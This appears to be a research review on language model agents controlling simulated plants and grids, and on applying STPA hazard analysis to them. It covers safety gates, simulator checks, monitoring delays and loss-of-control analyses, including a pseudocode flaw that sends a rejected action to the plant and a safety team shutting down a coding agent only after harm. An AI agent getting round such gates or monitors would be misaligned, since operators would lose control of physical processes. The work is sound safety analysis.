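When the agent orders a lower inflow, the control software may confirm that it has accepted the new setpoint. If the agent then records "inflow reduced", it has mistaken an accepted command for a physical result, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar error in simulated tasks such as booking and delivery. Each of their 227 tasks includes a change that upsets the original plan, such as a new price or a blocked route. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of them. No model reached 50%, even when the researchers allowed eight attempts and counted any success. They also tested four models without the changes, and all four did better.

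Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring errors. Agents kept following a plan after the situation had changed, misread the reason for a failure, or stopped once a corrective step succeeded, without checking that it had solved the problem. One agent moved resources to meet a demand and never noticed that part of the demand remained unmet. Such errors are therefore more than a theoretical concern, but the 35% covers every cause of failure, so it doesn't measure how often an agent will fail to check a valve.

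### Plausible errors with little direct evidence

None of the experiments described so far isolates the remaining mechanisms, though each could easily occur in a plant.

General knowledge from the agent's weights may override a fact about a particular plant. For example, once the feed tank holds a lighter liquid, a reading of 5.6 m means the true level is 7.0 m. Even if a note in the agent's context explains this, the agent may take the reading as the true level, because that is usually correct in training text and in most plants. A wrong answer alone would not show whether the agent preferred its general knowledge or overlooked the note.

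The agent may also misread a unit or a tag, the short code that identifies an instrument. For example, a meter might report an inflow of 60 m³/h as 16.7 litres a second. If the agent reads this as 16.7 m³/h and the outflow is 40 m³/h, it will conclude that the tank is draining by 23.3 m³/h when it is filling by 20 m³/h. It would then probably add feed. It would misread every later reading from the meter in the same way, so the error could persist for as long as the agent ran.

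In a multi-agent system, one agent can pass a false statement to another. Lin and colleagues list communication as one of the five places where agent errors arise. A monitoring agent might infer from a command that the valve is closed and write "valve closed" in its report. An advising agent that receives the report can't tell whether anyone measured the valve's position. If three agents then repeat the statement, it still rests on a single inference. The diagnosis of column separation passed from shift to shift at Enbridge in the same way.

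### Have newer models closed the gap?

Longer context windows have helped with some tasks. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at limits between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens and found no clear difference in the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which can both take in about a million tokens. On a test of reproducing research papers, however, the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 60% to 38% at the lowest limit.

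The tasks were forgiving, however, because a coding agent can recover most of what a summary omits by reading its own files. Salle and colleagues contrast two earlier results for a GPT-5 agent that used summaries. It scored 70.5 on a web-research test where the needed information is limited and easy to find, but 0.1 on a test where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Looking up the latest tank level resembles the first test, while calculating how much liquid has entered since midnight from hundreds of flow readings is more like the second.

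Results on business tasks are similar. One benchmark that Luo and colleagues used includes simulated office and online-shop work, such as checking invoices and updating stock records, with up to 100 tool calls per task. Success generally declined as descriptions of the environment grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. On tasks that mainly involved operating such systems, agents with the plain log succeeded 26% to 37% of the time. Luo and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to unreliable tool use, so a better picture of the situation would not fix all of it.

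The most recent evidence on changing conditions comes from *Words to World* (October 2026), which includes a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent observes and reasons. In 15 tasks with timing requirements, agents had to schedule actions and then verify that these had the required effect in time. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in ten of the tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models each did so in eight. With only 15 tasks, that difference could be chance, and the test is too unlike Hui and colleagues' for a direct comparison with their 35%. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but these three had not closed it, since they still failed a third or more of the tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

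### From text tasks to a plant

A plant differs from these tests in ways that could make drift either less or more likely. The feed-tank agent receives a new level reading every five minutes, which can correct a mistake that would have counted as a failure in a benchmark. The 5% state drift rate from the chat questions therefore doesn't imply 14 dangerous commands across the agent's 288 decisions a day. The questions were also designed to test memory, and most measured a single answer, whereas process model drift requires the error to last.

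Errors are most likely to last when a new reading doesn't correct them. An agent can query the level again after a poor summary, just as a coding agent can reopen a file. But querying the plant won't recover an operator's spoken warning, or a doubt about the transmitter that was recorded only in the agent's earlier log. Unlike a reopened file, which shows what was last written to it, a new sensor reading can also be wrong, so even a diligent agent may confirm a false belief by checking again.

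An agent's mistakes in text tasks also rarely affect its later observations the way they do in a physical process. A shopping agent with an old price buys the wrong item, but its mistake doesn't usually make the next price harder to read. Benchmarks that score each answer separately leave out the kind of feedback that widened the error at the feed tank. Researchers can study that feedback only by letting an agent run a real or simulated process.

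## How well do agents run simulated plants and grids?

In published trials, language model agents have kept small simulated plants running and repaired many faults in them. The agents usually had correct information about the plant's state. Conventional controllers held processes steadier, in one case by a factor of ten. Most of the trials placed a simulator between the agent and the plant to catch bad commands, so their results are for the agent and simulator combined.

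### Propose, simulate and try again

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes the design that most of these experiments share. When a monitoring program detects a measurement outside its normal range, the language model proposes a command. A simulator predicts the command's effect on the plant, and a checking program compares the result with fixed limits. If the result breaks a limit, the software identifies that limit and prompts the model for another proposal. After a set number of failed attempts, a cautious fallback controller or a person takes over.

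Suppose the liquid in the feed tank is 6.5 m deep and the agent proposes to leave the inflow at 60 m³/h. With 40 m³/h flowing out, the simulator predicts a level of 7.5 m in half an hour, which is above the 7 m limit, so the checking program rejects the proposal. The agent then proposes 40 m³/h, the simulated level stays at 6.5 m, and the software passes the command on.

Retries help a capable model much more than a weak one. In a test without physics, Vyas and Mercangöz gave models a diagram of a machine's possible states and asked for a permitted route from a fault back to normal operation. On the largest diagrams, with 25 states and 300 permitted moves, GPT-4o's first route was valid 80% of the time, and up to five retries raised this to 100%. A small LLaMA model went from 25% to 30%. Many retries repeated a route the model had already tried, despite instructions in the prompt not to.

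Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, turn the design into a rule that a system should report a number only if a trusted solver produced it and it passed a separate check. In their test on scheduling electric car charging, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as one that called an optimisation program. The model can also consult such tools before it proposes anything, as in *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), where agents running a physical greenhouse could look up past data or call a prediction model.

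### Faults in a mixing plant and a reactor

In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) simulated a mixing module with four tanks, a central pump and eight valves. The agent received the plant's current state and a description of the equipment, and set the valves and the pump's power. One pipe was clogged, and the right response was to increase the pump's power.

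The test required 15 actions. Given a plain-text description of the plant, GPT-4o got all 15 right with one retry. Given the plant's simulation code instead, it got 12 right with six retries. GPT-4o-mini got 12 or 13 right in every format. These results are encouraging but small, because the test covered one fault and included no conventional controller for comparison. It is also unclear how much diagnosis the agent did. Gill and colleagues say it had to recognise the clog from the readings, but their pseudocode also gives the agent the type of fault.

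When the retries run out, the framework is supposed to hand over to a safety system, but the last step of the same pseudocode sends the latest rejected action to the plant. This does no harm in a simulation, but in a real plant it would bypass the check whenever the agent had repeatedly failed it.

*From Detection to Action*, a June 2026 study of fault-tolerant control, extended the trial to five faults, with ten runs of each. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the mixing module in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The published totals, 60 and 51, include ten runs that the list of faults doesn't account for. GPT-4o-mini failed in five of the ten runs with a weakened main pump because it switched that pump on along with the equipment the recovery plan called for. It also failed in four of the ten runs with a faulty sensor because it sent liquid through a bypass although the normal route still worked.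 Retries fixed only about a third of the sensor-fault runs that needed correcting, but all of those with a clog, a leak or a failed pump.

The second plant was a simulated chemical reactor. The agent chose new setpoints for temperature, level and inflow, and ordinary controllers carried them out. A run counted as a failure if the fallback controller had to step in, even if the reactor kept working. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. The hardest fault was a cooling valve stuck almost shut. GPT-4.1-mini handled it every time, after about two retries on average, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded only four times in ten.

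In both plants, a monitoring program identified the fault and told the agent what it was. The researchers did this deliberately, because diagnosis usually takes broader evidence and stronger reasoning. So the success rates measure whether an agent knows what to do once it has the right diagnosis. Given the right diagnosis, the operators at Three Mile Island and Marshall would probably have known what to do too.

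### Agents against conventional controllers

Vyas and Mercangöz also tested agents on a laboratory rig with two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. The agent set the power of both heaters to keep their average temperature on target. They compared it with a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which bases its correction on the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

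| Setting | Controller | Average error (degrees) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | PID | 0.76 |
| Hardware | GPT-3.5 | 1.03 |
| Simulation | PID | 0.21 |
| Simulation | GPT-3.5 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | GPT-4o | 0.82 |
| Simulation | GPT-4o-mini | 1.29 |
| Simulation | Two LLaMA models | 1.88 and 2.12 |

The paper's abstract calls the agent's performance "similar" to PID. That is defensible for the hardware, where GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than PID's. In the simulation, GPT-3.5's error was almost three times as large as PID's, and GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5. A PID controller also costs almost nothing to run.

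*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) used a stronger baseline and a harder plant. The plant was a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids by boiling it, and both products were supposed to be 99% pure. Every five minutes the agent received the purities, the feed conditions, the positions of the controls and the accumulated error, and proposed a purity target for each product. A model-predictive controller then adjusted the flows. The baseline was the same controller with the operator's fixed targets and no agent. The main results are for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

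The agent scored better than the baseline at bringing the column to its target from a poor starting point, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Rosenthal compared accumulated errors at the 95th percentile, which describes the bad runs, and found 58.6 for the agent and 162.1 for the baseline. About 416 of the agent's 800 runs on this task collapsed before the end, and the error figure probably leaves those runs out.

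The agent was about ten times worse than the baseline at keeping the column on target when the feed changed, with an error of 3.90 against 0.38. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, was also worse than the baseline, by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Rosenthal concludes that plants should leave this job to conventional control and use an agent only when targets need replanning.

Much of the damage came from the agent changing its own target. When the feed flow rose by 20%, product purity fell. In six of ten runs at one operating point, the agent treated the lower value as its new target and kept moving the target as purity got worse. Its readings were correct throughout. The prompt had told it to minimise the error without saying which target the error referred to, and adding one instruction cut the number of such runs from six to none. This was strictly a mistake about the goal, not process model drift,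 but it grew in the same way, because each wrong target produced a reading that seemed to support the next one.

Rosenthal then added a safety gate that ran a copy of the column's state forward for 30 minutes under the proposed targets and blocked any proposal that broke one of nine limits. In the same test, this cut the median accumulated error from 6.40 to 0.49. But the gate let the first wrong steps through in every affected run, because none of them broke a limit within 30 minutes. When it blocked a later proposal, it returned to the last accepted target, which the earlier steps had already moved. No run that Rosenthal checked got back to the original purity within the hour.

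The gate also caused problems. Of its 590 interventions, 534 happened because the 99% purity target was exactly on a safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, the gate blocked the first command in all 50 runs, so none could start. Still, 318 of the interventions replaced a bad proposal from the agent with the correct target.

Quick tests can mislead people choosing a model. An earlier candidate in Rosenthal's project, a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters, seemed adequate when given one decision at a time but could not stay consistent over a sequence of them. Two other models, given the same prompt, held the column on target with no measurable error.

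In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) limit what each agent can do by giving it one control loop and a single variable. When two agents' requests conflict, fixed rules decide between them, for instance by taking the larger request. In one version, a slower Claude-based agent coordinates them instead. They tested the approach on the ventilation of a dairy barn over four days of mixed-season weather, with the small model Qwen 2.5 7B making decisions every five minutes on a consumer graphics card. Each decision came with a written reason for the logbook.

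The fixed rules settle a conflict the same way whatever the language model writes, which is an advantage over trusting the model to settle it. But the rules act on requests derived from measurements. If a thermometer in the barn reads five degrees low, the agent will request too little ventilation, and the rules cannot detect the error.

### Repairing and searching power grids

In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) gave agents three standard test networks with up to 29 simultaneous problems, such as overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. The largest network had 69 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The agents saw each network's layout, the status of its equipment and a list of every problem. They could operate switches, install and run batteries, or reduce customers' demand. The software tried each plan on a copy of the network and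 undid it if the network had not improved.

Four of the six models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) solved every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 63% and GPT-4.1-nano 44%. Zhang and colleagues compared the models only with each other, although they say that the system outperforms traditional methods. They leave to future work a comparison with optimal power flow, the standard mathematical method for finding the best settings within a network's limits. The agents could also install a new battery beside an overloaded line, which control room operators normally can't do.

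Other systems leave less of the calculation to the agent. In *GridMind* (2025), by Jin, Kim and Kwon, the agent calls an optimal power flow solver, and every model tested succeeded every time on a 118-bus network. The solver does the mathematics, so the result mostly shows that the models can call it correctly. Diagnosis is harder. A system from Rojas and colleagues that looks for ways to fix a network after equipment goes offline repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut total violations by 52.3%.

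Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, provide the comparison with simple methods that Zhang and colleagues lack, though on a different task. Their grid has 39 buses and 46 lines and transformers that might fail. That makes

46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035

possible pairs of failures. The agent had to find the 20 pairs that would cause the worst overloads, but could check only 80 pairs exactly.

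| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
| --- | --- |
| Script that checks pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The script beat every agent, although the agents could have copied it because their tools included the ranking it used. GPT-5.5's results varied widely across the eight versions of the grid. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but rarely submitted a report. None of the agents tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for changing the generators' output. The test used a simplified model of power flow without voltages, and stronger language models have come out since, so how the agents ranked matters less than that a very simple rule beat them all.

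### Can an agent answer in time?

For slow processes, an agent's speed is a smaller problem than its accuracy. The table lists the reported response times, or the limit the researcher set, beside the time available.

| Process | Response time | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two heaters, hardware | 34 s on average, 73 s at most | The heaters kept running |
| Two heaters, simulated | 12 s on average, 93 s at most | 30 s planning interval, with the simulation paused |
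| Mixing module, GPT-4.1-mini | 2.4 s to plan and 2.2 s to choose actions; 33 s for a whole run | A few seconds to minutes between interventions |
| Reactor, GPT-4.1-mini | 2.1 s per proposal; 52 s for a whole run | Seconds to minutes |
| Distillation column | Limit of 60 s for 95% of decisions | 5 minutes |
| Grid-Agent's networks | Under 6 s to over 16 s, depending on the model | No limit set |

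The level in the feed tank rises by 2 m an hour, so a 34-second delay means an error of about 2 cm. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour to act in 2003, so a 16-second delay would not have been a problem. However, a real regional grid is far larger than a 69-bus test network and would take longer to analyse. *From Detection to Action* acknowledges that agents of this kind are too slow for protection that must act in milliseconds.

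While the agent was retrying on the heater rig, the heaters stayed at their last setting and the temperatures kept changing. New readings then didn't match what the agent expected, which led to more retries and longer delays. Vyas and Mercangöz think this explains most of the difference between 34 seconds on the hardware and 12 in the simulation. They had not set out to test stale information, but the retries produced it. Pausing the simulation avoided the problem, but a real plant can't be paused in the same way.

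### What the simulator will approve by mistake

A simulator needs a starting state, and in a plant that state comes from the sensors. Let *h* be the true level of the feed tank and *ĥ* the level according to the transmitter. With inflow *q*ᵢₙ, outflow *q*ₒᵤₜ and cross-section *A*, the levels after *T* hours are

simulated level = *ĥ* + (*q*ᵢₙ − *q*ₒᵤₜ)/*A* × *T*

true level = *h* + (*q*ᵢₙ − *q*ₒᵤₜ)/*A* × *T*

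The difference is *h* − *ĥ* for every *T*, so even a simulation with perfect physics can carry the original error forward unchanged.

Ninety minutes after the transmitter sticks, the tank level is 7.0 m, but the transmitter still reads 4.0 m. The agent proposes to leave the inflow at 60 m³/h. The simulator starts from the 4.0 m reading and predicts 5.0 m in half an hour, so the check passes, and the real tank overflows half an hour later. More retries would not help, because the software never rejects a proposal.

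The check can also block the right command. Suppose the plant requires the level to stay above 3.5 m, and the agent suspects the transmitter is faulty and proposes cutting the inflow to 20 m³/h. The simulator starts from 4.0 m and predicts 3.0 m after half an hour, so the software refuses the cut.

Similar trouble arises when the starting level is right but the simulator has the wrong tank area or lacks the fault that has occurred. *From Detection to Action* says that a digital twin can test actions only against faults modelled beforehand. It adds that noisy sensors, or a twin that doesn't match its plant, would call for extra safety margins.

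Rosenthal's experiment avoids the issue because the gate copies the exact state of the simulated column, which consists of 82 numbers for the composition and quantity of liquid at each stage. Instruments on a real column would measure only some of these, and software would have to estimate the rest. The gate's good results are therefore an upper limit on how well it would perform with real measurements.

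The software tests a plan on a copy of the grid, and the test is only as reliable as the copy's data. In August 2003, a copy built from MISO's data would have included a line that was already out of service. GridMind checks a stored result against a log of changes to the network model before reusing it. This catches outdated calculations, but not a line that tripped in the real grid and was never logged.

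### Did the experiments test false beliefs?

| Experiment | False, stale or missing readings | What the researchers scored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gill and colleagues | None reported | Correct actions and retries |
| *From Detection to Action* | A faulty sensor, which the software identified for the agent | Recovery, plans and actions |
| Vyas and Mercangöz | None on purpose; readings aged during retries on the hardware | Temperature error, and some temperature forecasts |
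| Rosenthal | None | Purity errors and broken limits |
| Zhang and colleagues | None reported | Problems solved, number of actions and time |
| Mylonas and colleagues | None | Reported failures, against a hidden recalculation |

None of these six experiments gave an agent a false reading without telling it. The closest case was the faulty sensor in the mixing module, where the agent already knew what was wrong. Rosenthal had planned to add a fault detector trained on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for decades to test such detectors. The plan failed because Rosenthal found no satisfactory way to translate that plant's 52 variables into those of a distillation column.

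The scoring mostly measures outcomes, and an agent can reach a good outcome from a mistaken belief. If the agent at the feed tank cuts the inflow because it misread a units label, the tank is safe for the moment and the run counts as a success, even though another misreading could lead the agent to raise the inflow when it shouldn't.

Mylonas and colleagues come closer to scoring what an agent claims to know. Their benchmark gives credit for a reported failure only if the agent had also checked it, and it defines a "false-safe" rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from the checked part of the report. This is useful for control rooms, where an unmentioned danger may look like a clean result. However, the rate could not be very informative in this trial, because there were 52 dangerous cases and the report had room for only 20. Even a perfect agent would have left out 32, or 62%.

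The only direct measurement of an agent's process model in the six is small. Vyas and Mercangöz compared a language model's temperature forecasts for a heater with the solution of the physical equation. Between 3 and 30 seconds, the correct temperature rose by about half a degree while the forecast rose by 3.7 degrees, and the error grew steadily from 0.1 to 3.3 degrees. They found that models sometimes ignored the heat escaping from the heater or tried to calculate the whole period in a single step.

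## What does STPA find when the controller is a language model agent?

The commands that can make the feed tank overflow are the same whether a person, a control program or a language model agent sets the inflow. The loss scenarios differ, because an agent can form false beliefs in ways that a person or a control program can't.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Analysts of the feed tank might start with two losses, injury to people nearby and damage to equipment. The hazards that could lead to them are a level above 7 m, close to the rim, and an empty tank, which could ruin the pump that draws from it. Shutting off the feed whenever something looks doubtful is therefore not a safe remedy, because it could empty the tank. With no inflow and 40 m³/h going out, a tank at 4.0 m is empty within an hour.

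The control structure has four controllers, if the high-level switch closes a separate valve on the feed line.

| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Sets the agent's goals and limits; can take over | Level and flows on a screen; the agent's reports |
| Agent | Sends an inflow setpoint every five minutes | Level and flows; the operator's messages; its own notes |
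| Local controller | Moves the feed valve | Inflow meter |
| Safety switch and its logic | Closes the separate valve at 7 m | The switch's own level sensor |

This diagram already shows two weaknesses. The operator's screen and the agent get the level from the same transmitter, so comparing the agent's figure with the screen is not an independent check. No signal shows whether the switch still works, so the operator and the agent could both be relying on a safeguard that has failed.

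Analysts have applied STPA to ordinary level control. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, a study of the molten steel level in a casting mould, highlights unsafe commands, slow actuators and inaccurate sensors. All three can occur at the feed tank too.

### Four unsafe commands

Each type of unsafe control action has at least one example at the tank.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
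| Not given | The agent does not cut the inflow to the outflow or below while the real level is above 6 m | Level above 7 m |
| Given | The agent stops the inflow while the real level is below 1 m | Tank runs empty |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent raises the inflow above 50 m³/h before anyone has checked the high-level switch | Level above 7 m |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent cuts the inflow but restores it while the real level is still above 6 m | Level above 7 m |

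The 6 m limit comes from a worst case in which the feed line carries its assumed maximum of 80 m³/h and the outflow stops. The level then rises 8 m an hour and takes seven and a half minutes to go from 6 m to 7 m, which gives the agent time to make at least one more decision.

The words "to the outflow or below" are there because Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider numerical commands that are too large, too small or in the wrong direction. If an agent only lowers the inflow from 60 to 50 m³/h, the level still rises by 1 m an hour.

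### Why the agent might not cut the inflow

In the first of these commands, the real level is 6.5 m, but the agent believes it is below 6 m, and the inflow stays at 60 m³/h. The agent could arrive at this false belief through any of the handbook's four routes to a flawed process model.

The controlling agent may receive wrong feedback from another agent. Suppose a monitoring agent reports a level of 4.0 m that it copied from its own earlier summary, without querying the transmitter. One requirement would be that every level in the controlling agent's input come directly from the plant's data server, with the instrument's tag and the time of measurement. Engineers can test this by planting a false level in the monitoring agent's report and checking that it never reaches the controlling agent.

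Even with correct feedback, the agent's state may drift, so that it plans from an old reading of 4.0 m. The agent should therefore be required to state the level it is acting on with every command, and ordinary software should reject the command if that level differs from the latest reading by more than 0.25 m. Engineers can test this check by filling the agent's log with old readings. The check works only if the agent used the level it stated to choose the command.

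Feedback can also arrive in time and then age while the agent works, for instance because the vendor's servers are busy. In the worst case, when the level rises by 8 m an hour, a reading stays within 0.25 m of the truth for only

0.25 / 8 = 0.031 hours, or about 1.9 minutes

The software should therefore reject any command based on a reading more than 100 seconds old, and engineers can test this check by delaying the agent's reply by two minutes. The limit is tight because an agent in the heater experiments sometimes took 73 seconds to respond.

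In the last scenario, the agent gets no feedback about which liquid is in use. The plant switches to the liquid that is 20% lighter, and the transmitter reports a true level of 6.5 m as 5.2 m. The staff agree on the switch at a shift meeting, where a human controller would have heard about it, but the agent's input has no field for the liquid. The plant should send the liquid's density with each reading, and the software should suspend the agent's authority if the density doesn't match the transmitter's calibration. A simulated change of liquid would test this.

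Rejecting a bad command is not enough, because the unsafe control action here is failing to cut the inflow. After a rejection, the inflow stays at 60 m³/h and the tank keeps filling. Every rejection must therefore trigger a safe action. The local controller could match the inflow to the measured outflow and alert the operator, which guards against both overflowing and running empty. Even if the two meters disagreed by 2 m³/h, the level would drift by only 0.2 m an hour and take five hours to go from 6 m to 7 m.

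The analysis must also cover a correct command that has no effect. If the agent orders an inflow of 40 m³/h and the valve jams, the local controller may still confirm the new setpoint. The software should compare the measured inflow with the setpoint a minute after each command, and engineers can test this check by blocking the valve.

None of these requirements would catch the transmitter that sticks at 4.0 m. If it keeps sending that figure with a current timestamp, the reading looks fresh, has the right tag and agrees with the level the agent states. Catching the fault requires comparing the reading with the flow meters or with a working high-level switch. The analysis also depended on knowledge from outside STPA, namely that language models reuse old values and copy one another's summaries.

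### How well does the method fit a neural network?

STPA diagrams show a controller's process model and control algorithm as separate boxes, and the remedy depends on which one is wrong. Suppose the agent leaves the inflow too high. Its estimate of the level may have been wrong, in which case better feedback could correct it, but if it chose to wait despite a correct estimate, it needs a different rule. A neural network has no visible boundary between the two boxes. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) treats them as parts that analysts may include or leave out. Analysts who leave them out don't have to locate the boundary, but they lose their means of explaining an incorrect estimate.

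The best reply is that nobody can see the boundary in a person either, and STPA can still analyze human controllers. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that humans and AI systems both rely on very large neural networks that are hard to inspect, though they add that the two may differ greatly in speed and in other ways.

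Engineers can also rerun an agent's decision with one input changed, which they can't do with a person's. At Three Mile Island, for example, nobody could repeat the morning to see what the operators would have done with a different pressuriser reading. If an agent orders 60 m³/h whether its input gives the level as 3 m or 7.5 m, the level is not affecting its decision.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on such experiments. The researchers trained a simulated delivery drone by reinforcement learning, divided its mission into phases and tested each phase under disturbances. When flying around a tree, the drone succeeded every time in calm air, but in only 55% of runs in a 9 m/s wind and 40% at 18 m/s. Even in calm air, it sometimes passed closer to the tree than the researchers' 0.25 m minimum, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

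Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. This is generous, because the drone failed 5% of runs at that speed. The baseline test had only 20 runs, and a drone that fails 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. They acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding every loss scenario.

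Experiments of this kind also start with a network that is already trained. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, found that most studies looked only at how a system operates after deployment, although a failure may originate in the training or the data. A plant that rents its model from a vendor usually can't examine either.

A second difficulty is that analysts check only the commands in their diagram, but an agent with general-purpose tools may issue others. It might raise an alarm limit to silence a nuisance alarm. Designers can address this by restricting the agent to the commands in the diagram. At the feed tank, the software could accept only a single number between 0 and 80.

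In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (January 2026), Doshi, Hong and colleagues propose this approach for an office agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason in its email to colleagues.

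Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by asking what each affected person values, such as privacy, and treating the opposite of each value as a loss. They derive two requirements from these losses and turn them into rules that a computer can check. The first is that emails must not reveal an event's private details to people who aren't attending it, and the second is that every attendee must be emailed after each change.

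Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and check it against four lists: calls to block, calls that must follow another call, calls to allow, and calls that need the user's confirmation. At the feed tank, the software could block any change to an alarm limit, require a cut when the level reading passes 6 m, allow small changes between 3 m and 5 m, and ask the operator about any inflow above 60 m³/h. The list of required calls is the most valuable here, because software that only blocks commands can't issue one the agent has omitted.

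The researchers checked a model of their design with Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is a strong result about the model, but the researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If a private event is labelled "public", the email goes out, just as a rule that requires a cut above 6 m does nothing while a stuck transmitter reads 4.0 m. Doshi and colleagues say that safety-critical settings may warrant very limited autonomy, or no agent at all.

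An agent may also respond differently to the same input. This hardly affects the list of unsafe control actions, since analysts include any unsafe command the agent could issue, however rarely, but it makes testing harder. Suppose the agent misreads the level once in 1,000 decisions. A test of 100 decisions would miss the problem 90% of the time, yet at 288 decisions a day the agent would misread the level about twice a week.

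Fixing a model's settings doesn't reliably stop its output from varying between runs. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had two models analyse the same system three times each with the randomness setting at zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 unsafe control actions every time, but Claude Sonnet 4's count varied, averaging 253. The practical way to enforce the requirements is with ordinary software, which gives the same result each time.

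Finally, the vendor may update the model after the plant has tested it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a swap can leave monitoring software tuned to the old model. STPA can handle this by adding the vendor to the diagram as a controller whose command is "replace the model". This leads to the requirement that the agent loses its authority whenever the model's version differs from the one that passed the tests. Engineers can test this requirement by swapping in another version. But Tetteh and colleagues warn that hosted models can change without notice, so the model may change while its version name stays the same. Running the model on the plant's own hardware would prevent these unannounced changes.

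### Published analyses of AI agents

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The three controllers in their diagram are a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent, which changes the company's code. In one unsafe control action, similar to a late cut at the feed tank, the safety team shuts the agent down only after it has produced something harmful, because the warning arrived late or the team's approval procedure was slow. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for an agent that works so fast.

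They report that STPA needed little adaptation. This is evidence that the method is usable on agents, but not that its findings are correct, because they had no operating data to confirm any of the hazards. They also say that other analysts would plausibly produce a different diagram and different hazards from the same documents.

Barrett and colleagues address the need for outside knowledge with a table of prompts that help analysts think of causes specific to AI, such as an AI system that processes information much faster than the person controlling it. The table could help engineers who have never heard of state drift. But in their diagram a human is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process, and they leave automated AI controllers, such as the feed-tank agent, out of scope. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Like Doshi's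 and Carlucci's teams, they don't put a language model in charge of a physical process.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a critique of responsible AI practice, leaves open whether STAMP, the theory behind STPA, will prove useful for AI systems. It adds that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to mistake passing it for proof of safety. The feed tank requirements carry this risk because they look thorough and all have tests, yet an agent could pass every test and the tank could still overflow because of a stuck transmitter.

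### Language models as the analysts

Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft candidate loss scenarios and a second instance group them. The attraction is the saving in labour. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a small system with 20 commands. Four types of unsafe control action for each command, and four kinds of loss scenario for each of those, make

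20 × 4 × 4 = 320

scenarios to write and maintain.

Early results were poor. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that in two earlier studies, about half or less of the models' output was correct. They also report that *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a case study with ChatGPT, found the results unreliable without human intervention.

Their own figures look far better. They gave GPT-4o the handbook's diagram of the aircraft brakes and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the loss scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

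The 98% figure appears too high. The prompt also contained hazards from the handbook's other examples, including a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to these. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The researchers had defined an incorrect scenario as one that doesn't pertain to the system, but the reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. Not counting those 22 as correct leaves 27 of the 50 scenarios, or 54%, which is close to the earlier studies. The handbook may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, as the researchers acknowledge.

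Precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, does not measure what the model leaves out, which matters more in a hazard analysis. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, had four models identify the control components, such as sensors and actuators, in 100 patents. They measured both precision and recall, which is the share of the real components that a model found.

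| Procedure | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One query | 66% | 57% |
| Four queries, answers pooled | 92% | 17% |
| Four queries, then four rounds of checking | 81% | 74% |

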